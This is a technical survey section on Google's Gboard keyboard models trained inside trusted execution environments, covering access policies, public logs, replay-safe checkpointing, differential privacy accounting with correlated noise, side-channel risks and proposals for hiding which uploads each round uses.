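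Meta had already used a TEE for federated learning in Papaya, its system of 2021. Phones still computed the updates, and the TEE only helped to add them up:

1. The phone checks the TEE's software and opens an encrypted channel to it.
2. From a random seed of 16 bytes, the phone generates a mask as long as the model. It adds the mask to its update, sends the result to an ordinary server, and sends the seed to the TEE.
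3. The ordinary server adds up the masked updates as they arrive.
4. Once enough phones have reported, the TEE regenerates their masks from the seeds and gives the server the sum of the masks to subtract.

The server therefore learns only the total. Huba and colleagues kept the updates out of the TEE because moving data into it is slow. They estimated that moving in updates from 1,000 phones would take 6.5 seconds for a 20-megabyte model, whereas the seeds total 16 kilobytes. Phones also don't have to wait for one another, unlike in cryptographic secure aggregation. When many phones trained at once, training without fixed rounds reached the target quality about five times faster than Meta's round-based version.

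In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) pointed out that outsiders could not verify Papaya's privacy. They proposed running every server step that handles unprotected data inside TEEs, with published code. In the paper's first version, phones still computed the updates, but a March 2025 revision described how to move that work to the server too.

Google first used this design for statistics. Gboard uses it to find new words in more than 900 languages, according to InfoQ (2025). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which a language model inside a TEE sorted transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. Training is harder to protect because the program reuses the same texts over thousands of rounds.

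### One upload, step by step

In the system of 2026, one phone's text takes the following route:

1. While the phone is charging and on Wi-Fi, it selects the text that the training task needs. It downloads a public encryption key and an access policy, which lists the programs that may ever process the upload.
2. The phone checks that a public log contains both the policy and the software of the key management service that issued the key.
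3. The phone encrypts the text, binds the policy to it cryptographically and uploads both to ordinary storage. Its part is now over.
4. When enough uploads have arrived, Google starts a root machine, a TEE that runs the training program. The key management service, itself a cluster of TEEs, compares the root machine's software with the policy and hands over decryption keys only if they match.
5. The root machine checks the software of several worker machines, which are also TEEs, and divides the computation among them.
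6. The program trains with clipping and BLT noise, and releases only the resulting models to Google.

The phone checks only the key management service, which then checks the root machine, which checks the workers. The phone can therefore upload its text before the training machines have started.

The access policy contains the full text of the Python training program and digests of the software beneath it, from the firmware up. In Daly and colleagues' published example, the program calculates its own ρ and stops with an error if the result exceeds 0.58.

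Without the log, Google could show auditors one policy and give selected phones another. Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Anyone can add entries to it, but nobody can secretly remove them. Phones reject any policy that is missing from the log, so auditors can see every policy a phone might accept by reading the log instead of inspecting phones.

Publishing policies makes a bad one visible but doesn't prevent it. The phone checks that Google has signed and published the policy, but it can't check whether the program in the policy protects anyone. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor. Google's production system did not require one as of March 2025.

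Google can still keep parts of the training secret, such as the model's design, by loading them while the program runs. The privacy guarantee still holds if the secret code processes one user's data at a time and keeps no data between users, because the published program then clips each user's result and adds noise. If the secret code processed many users together, it could copy one person's text into everyone's results, and the noise would no longer be enough to hide it.

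The design also protects against fake phones. With secure aggregation alone, a dishonest operator could combine one real update with thousands of fake all-zero updates, and the total would expose the real one. The published program adds the full noise whatever the other updates contain, so the guarantee holds even if every other update is fake.

### Why a crash must not repeat a release

Training runs last for weeks, and when machines fail, the program has to resume from a saved state. If it then releases the same round's model a second time with independent noise, Google gets two noisy results from the same data. This doubles the privacy parameter ρ, and averaging 100 such releases would reduce the noise to a tenth.

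Reusing the old noise would not solve the problem. Eichner and colleagues explain that an operator could run a computation once with a person's data and once without it, then subtract one result from the other. This would cancel the noise and leave exactly that person's contribution.

The system therefore limits where a program can resume. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, saves its state after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If the root machine fails in round 206, its replacement may continue from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205. It may not go back to the state saved after round 199, because it would then release the model from round 200 again.

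To enforce this rule, the key management service records which saved state belongs to the latest release. The root machine can release a new model only if it updates this record in the same step.

The service keeps the record and the decryption keys in the same database, which exists only in the memory of several TEEs. If one TEE fails, the others still hold copies. If an operator restarts them all to erase the record, the keys are erased too, and nobody can read the uploads any more.

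### Collect first, schedule afterwards

When phones did the training, some contributed again as soon as their timers allowed. In the new system, all the uploads are in storage before round 1, so the program can use each one once before it uses any a second time. This order puts as many rounds as possible between a phone's contributions.

The English model had about 11.8 million uploads and cohorts of 6,500, so one pass through the uploads took 1,822 rounds, the population limit for that many uploads. In a 5,000-round run, a phone that contributed in round 1 would contribute again in rounds 1,823 and 3,645. About three-quarters of the phones would contribute three times, and the rest twice.

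The table compares this with an English model trained on phones that could contribute once every six days.

| After 5,000 rounds with cohorts of 6,500 | Training on phones | Training in TEEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum participations | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum separation | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| Noise multiplier z needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Squared sensitivity, from 2ρz² | 42.2 | 12.4 |

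The squared sensitivity fell by a factor of 3.4, more than the 2.7-fold drop in the number of participations. The rest of the gain comes from the wider spacing and a better noise matrix. The run on phones used a preset BLT matrix, while the TEE program computed a suitable one once it knew the number of uploads, so training no longer relied on a forecast of the separation.

The run on phones actually used z = 7.38. By the same calculation, its ρ after 5,000 rounds was about 0.39.

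Because the two matrices differ, the noise multipliers don't measure exactly how much the noise harms the model. Daly and colleagues argue that the multipliers understate the improvement, since a model tolerates a given multiplier better when the matrix is designed for fewer and more widely spaced contributions.

### More phones take part

For the Japanese model described earlier, training on phones had reached 8.5 million devices in 38 days. The new system collected text from 17.8 million devices in about six days and used all of it. Uploading text takes much less work than training, so phones rarely failed to finish. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable text.

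The wider coverage should also make the model more representative, since the new system used all 17.8 million about equally.

The new run, like the one on phones, needed 19.5 million contributions over 3,000 rounds. One pass through the uploads took 2,738 rounds, so about 1.7 million phones had to contribute a second time. The privacy guarantee must also hold for those phones, so the program has to add enough noise to protect two contributions from the same phone, even though nine phones in ten made only one.

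Daly and colleagues therefore recommend ending a run just before it would require another contribution from anyone. They also calculate that, for a fixed total number of contributions, larger cohorts and fewer rounds improve the signal-to-noise ratio. But each increase in cohort size helps a model less, so it may not learn enough in fewer rounds. They tried only one configuration per model and leave finding the best compromise to future work.

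Waiting for more uploads also leaves less time for training, because the decryption keys expire. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six, 24 days remain.

### The live test

Google tested the English model on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The model helps the keyboard correct words, complete them and predict the next one.

| | Production model | Best model trained in TEEs |
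| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Words per minute and words modified | baseline | neutral |

The new ρ is a third of the old one, but ε falls less steeply, from about 7.5 to about 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, judging by the values Google published for earlier models. The best-informed attacker, starting from even odds, could correctly guess whether a phone took part 63% of the time instead of 71%.

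Daly and colleagues recalculated the production model's ρ as if both models had used the same kind of noise mechanism. They don't give confidence intervals for the typing results or say how far the two models differed in other ways. They write that the new system gives better accuracy, but in the live test typing was only about as good as before. The evidence for stronger privacy is much firmer, since it follows from the participation schedule.

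Google can see which encrypted uploads the program reads in each round, so the guarantee can't include the privacy amplification that hidden participation would bring.

### The text leaves the phone

In June 2026, Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* stated that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". The new system, which Daly and colleagues announced on 2 October, does send the text to Google's servers, but in a form that Google should be unable to read.

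Google's researchers had prepared for this change by redefining federated learning. A widely used 2019 definition required raw data to stay with each participant. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed requiring that people keep control over their data and over the programs that may use it. The new definition covers a system that uploads encrypted text, but it drops the requirement that was easiest for users to understand.

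Users no longer have to trust Google not to look at individual updates, because someone would now have to break the hardware's protection as well as get access to the servers. But an attacker who did both would get the text itself, without having to reconstruct words from an update. The attacker would also have longer to try, since the encrypted text is stored for days or weeks, whereas the old system combined updates immediately.

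The deadline for deleting the text is also weaker than it looks, because a TEE has no trusted clock. Phones do not upload text if the dates on the encryption key are clearly wrong. After the upload, however, a dishonest operator could give the key management service an old time and keep the text readable past the deadline. The policy's limits on what programs may do with the text, and how often, would still apply.

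Similar designs for private messages have drawn criticism from outside the companies that build them. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, starts from the principle that only the people in a conversation should have access to its content. Keyboard text includes much of what people write in such conversations.

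### Trust in chip makers and published code

A user of the new system has to trust the company that made the server's processor, because a dishonest or careless manufacturer could sign a false report about the software. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and Google don't work together against users. Eichner and colleagues also exclude flaws in the processor and attacks by someone with physical access to it. Van Overveldt and Ramage write that the word-discovery system's guarantees are "subject to the correctness of" the TEEs.

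The hardware proves which program ran, but not that the program is correct. If the 2021 accounting error had been in a published training program, the TEEs would have run the program as written and the log would have recorded it. Outsiders could have found the mistake only if someone with the necessary expertise had read the code.

The code that selects and encrypts text on the phone is harder to verify. Google publishes it, but phones rarely have suitable TEEs, and the code has to fit into apps that may be proprietary. Eichner and colleagues therefore limit the hardware proof to the server.

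### Side channels

A TEE hides the contents of memory, but an operator may still be able to observe which areas of memory a program touches, how long each step takes or how large its messages are. Researchers call these indirect sources of information side channels. AMD, Intel and Arm do not promise to protect against two important ones, the use of memory pages and of the processor's cache.

In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) measured such leaks on AMD hardware. One of their three test cases was the software Google had deployed to find frequent items across many phones. The way it ran depended on the private data, which allowed an attack on users' privacy even though the output was differentially private. In another test, custom code inside a TEE deliberately passed data to the machine's operator at 497 kilobits (about 62,000 characters) per second.

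None of the three test cases was model training, so the results don't show how much the Gboard system leaks. But both findings are relevant to it, because the training program also handles private data in the clear and lets Google load unpublished code that runs on each user's text. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that such code probably makes side-channel attacks more effective.

Side channels could also undermine the mathematical guarantee, which requires the noise to stay secret. Someone who learned the noise from the program's behaviour could subtract it from the released model.

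Zhang and colleagues tested partial remedies. One makes the program's memory use independent of the data, though general methods for doing this slow programs down considerably. Another adds noise to hide the remaining differences, much as differential privacy adds noise to results. AMD plans hardware changes that would close some side channels, but not those through memory pages and caches.

The problem extends beyond AMD. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined Intel's equivalent technology in *TDXRay* and wrote that most systems built on such hardware leave application developers to deal with side channels, though developers lack practical tools even to measure them. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations, and the "provably private" in their title does not cover these limitations.

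### Still small models

Moving the computation to servers was also supposed to allow larger models. In 2024, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters, mainly because phones lack the memory and computing power for more. The largest model Google has reported training in the new system has 10 million parameters, which is still within that limit.

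Larger models will probably need graphics processors that support the same protections and faster communication between the root machine and its workers. The 2026 experiments used as few as 14 machines. They also kept the old cohort size of 6,500, although the program could now draw far larger cohorts from its stored uploads. According to the scaling laws for private training, larger models need larger cohorts.

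## 2025 to 2026: counting the protection that comes from random participation

Google's guarantees for Gboard assume that an observer knows which phones joined each round. If participation were random and secret, the same noise could give a smaller ε, as it did in the 2017 Reddit experiment. But for years the server could not sample phones at random, and researchers had no good way to calculate the gain when noise is correlated across rounds. The secure-hardware system of 2026 largely removes the first obstacle, because all the uploads are in storage before training starts. New accounting methods address the second. The remaining problem is keeping the random choices secret from the server's operator.

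### Why the rounds can't be analysed separately

With correlated noise, one contribution changes several of the noisy rows of CX, so a privacy accountant can't simply add up the privacy losses of separate rounds.

Suppose each column of C contains a 1 followed by 0.5, the noise multiplier is 1, and a person joins each round with a probability of 1%. If they join round 1, row 1 shifts by one clip norm and row 2 by half a clip norm. If an observer measures row 1 in the direction of the person's update and finds a value of 4 clip norms, the observer should raise the probability that the person joined round 1 from 1% to about 25%. The original 1% then no longer limits what the observer can learn from row 2, because they read it with that knowledge.

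A few extremely unlikely values of row 1 would make the observer almost certain. Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026) point out in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* that a round-by-round proof has to hold even after such values, which loses all the amplification. Analysing the whole run at once avoids this, but the analysis then has to cover up to 2^T sets of rounds that a person could have joined.

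### Two methods from 2023

The 2023 BandMF paper included a theorem for cyclic Poisson sampling. For a matrix with b bands, the server splits people into b groups and uses the groups in turn. In each round, it tosses a biased coin for each member of the current group to decide who contributes. A person's chances to contribute are then b rounds apart and affect separate rows, so the ordinary accounting for independent noise applies to T/b rounds. The groups can be public, but the coin tosses must stay secret.

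More bands cancel noise better but weaken the amplification, because each round draws from a much smaller pool. With the English model's 11.8 million uploads, 6,500 per round and 400 bands, each group has 29,500 members. A member's chance of being picked is therefore 22%, compared with 0.055% if the server could draw from everyone.

Later that year, some of the same researchers published conditional composition, which works for general matrices. It divides the possible outputs of earlier rounds into good ones, which give little evidence about when the person took part, and bad ones. For good outputs, the accountant finds a simple distribution for each round that is at least as revealing as the real one, then combines the rounds as if they were independent. It adds the probability of the bad outputs to δ. The method overstates the privacy loss because it treats every good output as if it were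 nearly the worst one. Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, found this overstatement so large in their settings that they left the method out of their comparisons.

### Sampling with a minimum separation

Dong and Ganesh's own scheme is simple. In every round, the server tosses a coin for each person who has not contributed in the last b − 1 rounds. Cyclic sampling excludes everyone who could have contributed recently, whereas this scheme excludes only those who did. If q is the share of people needed per round, the coin's probability is

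p = q / (1 − (b − 1)q).

In the example with 11.8 million uploads, p is about 0.07% instead of 22%. The coin tosses and the list of people sitting out must stay secret, since the list shows who contributed recently.

To calculate the loss, Dong and Ganesh use Monte Carlo accounting, which estimates δ from simulated runs:

1. Simulate a run that includes the person: draw their rounds at random, add up the matching columns of C, and add noise.
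2. Calculate R, the probability of this output with the person's data divided by its probability without it.
3. Record 1 − e^ε/R, or zero if that is negative.
4. Repeat many times. The average estimates the δ that goes with the chosen ε.

A second calculation covers the opposite direction, from a run without the person to one with them.

Step 2 is the hard part, because R sums over every set of rounds the person might have joined. The minimum separation makes a shortcut possible. Let f_i be the ratio for round i onwards, given that the person is free to join round i. Then

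f_i = (1 − p) · f_{i+1} + p · r_i · f_{i+b},

with f_i = 1 after the last round. Here r_i is the ratio for the b rows that a contribution in round i would affect. The first term covers staying out of the round. The second covers joining it and then sitting out the next b − 1 rounds. The software works backwards from the last round, and f_1 is the R it needs.

An average over random samples can come out too low, so it is not a guarantee on its own. Before training, Dong and Ganesh test a list of noise levels against a stricter δ than the target. They train with the lowest level that passes, provided that every noisier level passes too. The noisiest level is a fallback that needs no test. The final δ includes the small chance that a level passes when it should have failed.

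Dong and Ganesh tried this on an existing production job whose purpose they keep confidential. The job fine-tunes a model for 7,200 rounds on 14.7 million examples, about 1,793 per round, with 256 bands and a guarantee of ε = 10 at δ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. Cyclic sampling needed a noise multiplier of 0.627, while the new scheme needed 0.47, a reduction of 25%. They report no accuracy figures for this job.

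The baseline was weak, though. The run uses fewer than 13 million examples, so a public schedule could use each example at most once. If the columns of C have length 1, as is usual for BandMF, the Gaussian mechanism then needs a noise multiplier of about 0.61 without any secrecy. The protection from random sampling has to offset the chance of drawing someone several times, and in this run the protection from cyclic sampling was not enough to do so.

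In an image-recognition test with 1,500 rounds, the new scheme was up to two percentage points more accurate than cyclic sampling at the same ε. Cyclic sampling can be more accurate at small ε, which Dong and Ganesh attribute to the safety margin in Monte Carlo accounting.

These results protect individual examples, but they can also protect users if each phone's clipped update is treated as one example. Dong and Ganesh also extend the scheme to data in which an example can belong to several people. They tested this extension on abstracts of scientific papers, treating each author as a user and including at most two papers per author. At ε = 2 and above, it beat both independent noise with sampling and BandMF without sampling.

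### Random allocation

Random allocation, also called balls-in-bins sampling, gives each person one random slot in a pass through the data. If a pass takes b rounds and a person draws slot i, they contribute in rounds i, i + b, i + 2b and so on. Everyone draws independently, so the number of contributors varies from round to round.

Random allocation suits stored uploads well. The English model's schedule already gave each phone one turn per pass, so random allocation could keep the same long separation and limit of three contributions. The table compares what the three schemes would require for that model.

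| Scheme | What must be random | What must stay secret | Chance of joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclic sampling, 400 bands | A coin toss every 400 rounds | Which group members contribute | 22% in the group's round |
| Minimum separation of 400 | A coin toss in every round a phone is free | Who contributes and who is sitting out | 0.07% in each such round |
| Random allocation | One slot per phone | Each phone's slot | 1 in about 1,800 for each slot |

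There are only b possible patterns of participation, so R is an average of b terms, even when the matrix has no bands. In 2024 Choquette-Choo and others used this fact for Monte Carlo accounting with correlated noise.

The number of simulated runs needed is proportional to 1/δ, which is a serious problem at Gboard's δ of 10⁻¹⁰. Dong and Ganesh's production case took 7.5 billion samples and 300 processor-days for each noise level. At 10⁻¹⁰, the same calculation would take about 130 times as long, or roughly 39,000 processor-days.

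Schuchardt and Kalinin avoid simulation with two direct calculations. The first computes the Rényi divergence of order α, which is a sum over every way of choosing α slots. Each term depends on how much the chosen slots overlap, that is, how similarly they affect the output. For a matrix with few bands, most pairs of slots don't overlap, and a recursion gives the exact sum. The computation grows exponentially with the number of bands, so for other matrices the software keeps only the largest overlaps and adds a penalty to cover the rest. The second calculation is a version of conditional composition.

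At δ = 10⁻⁵, the Rényi method required nearly the same noise as Monte Carlo accounting when ε was above roughly 2 to 4. Conditional composition was tighter at ε ≤ 1. Both give an unconditional guarantee. They change how much of the noise saving a developer can prove, not how much noise the scheme really needs.

With independent noise, random allocation protects privacy at least as well as Poisson sampling, which DP-FedAvg assumes and which decides by a separate coin toss whether each person joins each round. In *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, Feldman and Shenfeld (2026) report slightly better guarantees in nearly all settings at the same noise and average batch size. In one test, their faster and more exact accountant took 0.012 seconds and lowered the provable ε from 0.985 to 0.92. The accountant relies on each slot affecting its own separate row,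 so it does not apply to correlated noise.

Correlated noise also limits how much privacy a device gains from keeping its round secret. If joining round 100 changes the output in almost the same way as joining round 101, it hardly helps that an observer can't tell which round the device joined. Gboard's BLT matrices correlate noise across many rounds, so the effects of joining different rounds overlap a good deal.

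Repeating the same slot in every pass also weakens the protection somewhat. In calculations for 1,024 rounds, Dong and Ganesh found that sampling with a minimum separation reduced the mean squared error in the running sums by up to about 45% compared with random allocation, but made no difference with a single pass.

### When the code shuffles instead

Many training programs shuffle the data, cut it into batches of equal size, and report the ε that Poisson sampling would have given. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the true ε can be much larger, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to several passes over the data.

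Their worst case shows why. Suppose one person contributes 1, or 0 if their data is zeroed out, and everyone else contributes −1. With batches of 100, every batch adds up to −100 except that person's, which adds up to −98 with their data and −99 without it. If the noise is small, an attacker can identify that batch in either case. Under Poisson sampling, other people's coin tosses are independent of this person's, so they don't help an attacker find the batches that include this person.

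Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap between reported and true ε by attacking trained models. They trained a small image classifier on pictures of clothing, with shuffled batches of 100 and a reported ε of 1.0. Their attack showed, with 95% confidence, that the true ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the lower bound was only 0.96, which is consistent with the reported ε. Some programs also shuffle incorrectly, for example by forming the batches first and then shuffling only their order. With a reported ε of 0.1, that mistake gave a measured ε of 1.00.

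Shuffling can need less noise than Poisson sampling at large ε, according to *Scalable DP-SGD*. But nobody can yet calculate a tight ε for shuffling, and *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) still lists this as an open problem. This does not affect the Gboard guarantees, which do not rely on amplification.

### Hiding participation from the operator

Daly and colleagues propose, in one sentence each, two ways to keep Google from seeing whose uploads each round uses. They don't estimate the gain, and both methods would need much more proof.

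The first is verifiable shuffling. A program inside the secure hardware would put the uploads in a secret random order before training, so that Google could no longer match the items fetched in a round to the phones that sent them. Outsiders would need evidence that the program kept every upload exactly once and that Google could not influence the order. The shuffled items would need fresh encryption, and they would need equal lengths because an unusually long text would be easy to trace. The program's memory use must also not reveal the order, which current hardware does not guarantee.

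Even with a perfect shuffle, no tight calculation of the privacy loss exists when the shuffled list is split into equal batches. The program could use random allocation instead, but the operator would then see how many uploads each round contains, and the proofs assume these counts are secret.

*Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) proposes adding a random number of all-zero dummy contributions to each batch, so that the visible count no longer reveals the exact batch size. The privacy loss from revealing the padded count was below 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. A cohort of 6,500 would need about 80 dummies, or 1.2% more contributions.

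The dummies also help when a batch has a maximum size. Without dummies, removing one person from an overfull batch lets someone else in, so the sum changes by two contributions. With dummies, the analysis can treat the removed person as replaced by a dummy, so the sum changes by only one contribution. The proof builds on methods that start from the privacy loss of a single round, so BLT noise would need a new proof.

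Daly and colleagues' second proposal is to fetch more uploads than a round needs and secretly use only some of them. If the program fetched 65,000 uploads and used 6,500, Google would know only that each upload had a 10% chance of being used. If it fetched fixed groups of 65,000 in turn, this would be cyclic sampling with about 180 groups, and the 2023 theorem already gives the privacy accounting for that. But using the theorem would mean replacing BLT with a matrix of at most about 180 bands. Each phone would also have about 27 chances to contribute over 5,000 rounds, so some would contribute far more often than the current limit of three.

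The program would also have to treat used and unused uploads identically, including in its timing and its messages to the worker machines. The simplest way is to compute an update for every upload it fetches and multiply the unwanted updates by zero, which in this example takes ten times the computation. Sampling with a minimum separation would require even more, because almost any upload could be in any round, so the program would have to fetch nearly all of them every round to get the full benefit.

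Either proposal would also change what Google publishes. Sampling cannot lower ρ, because its benefit fades at high Rényi orders. The access policy would therefore have to give the guarantee in terms of ε and δ, and auditors would have to check a much longer calculation.
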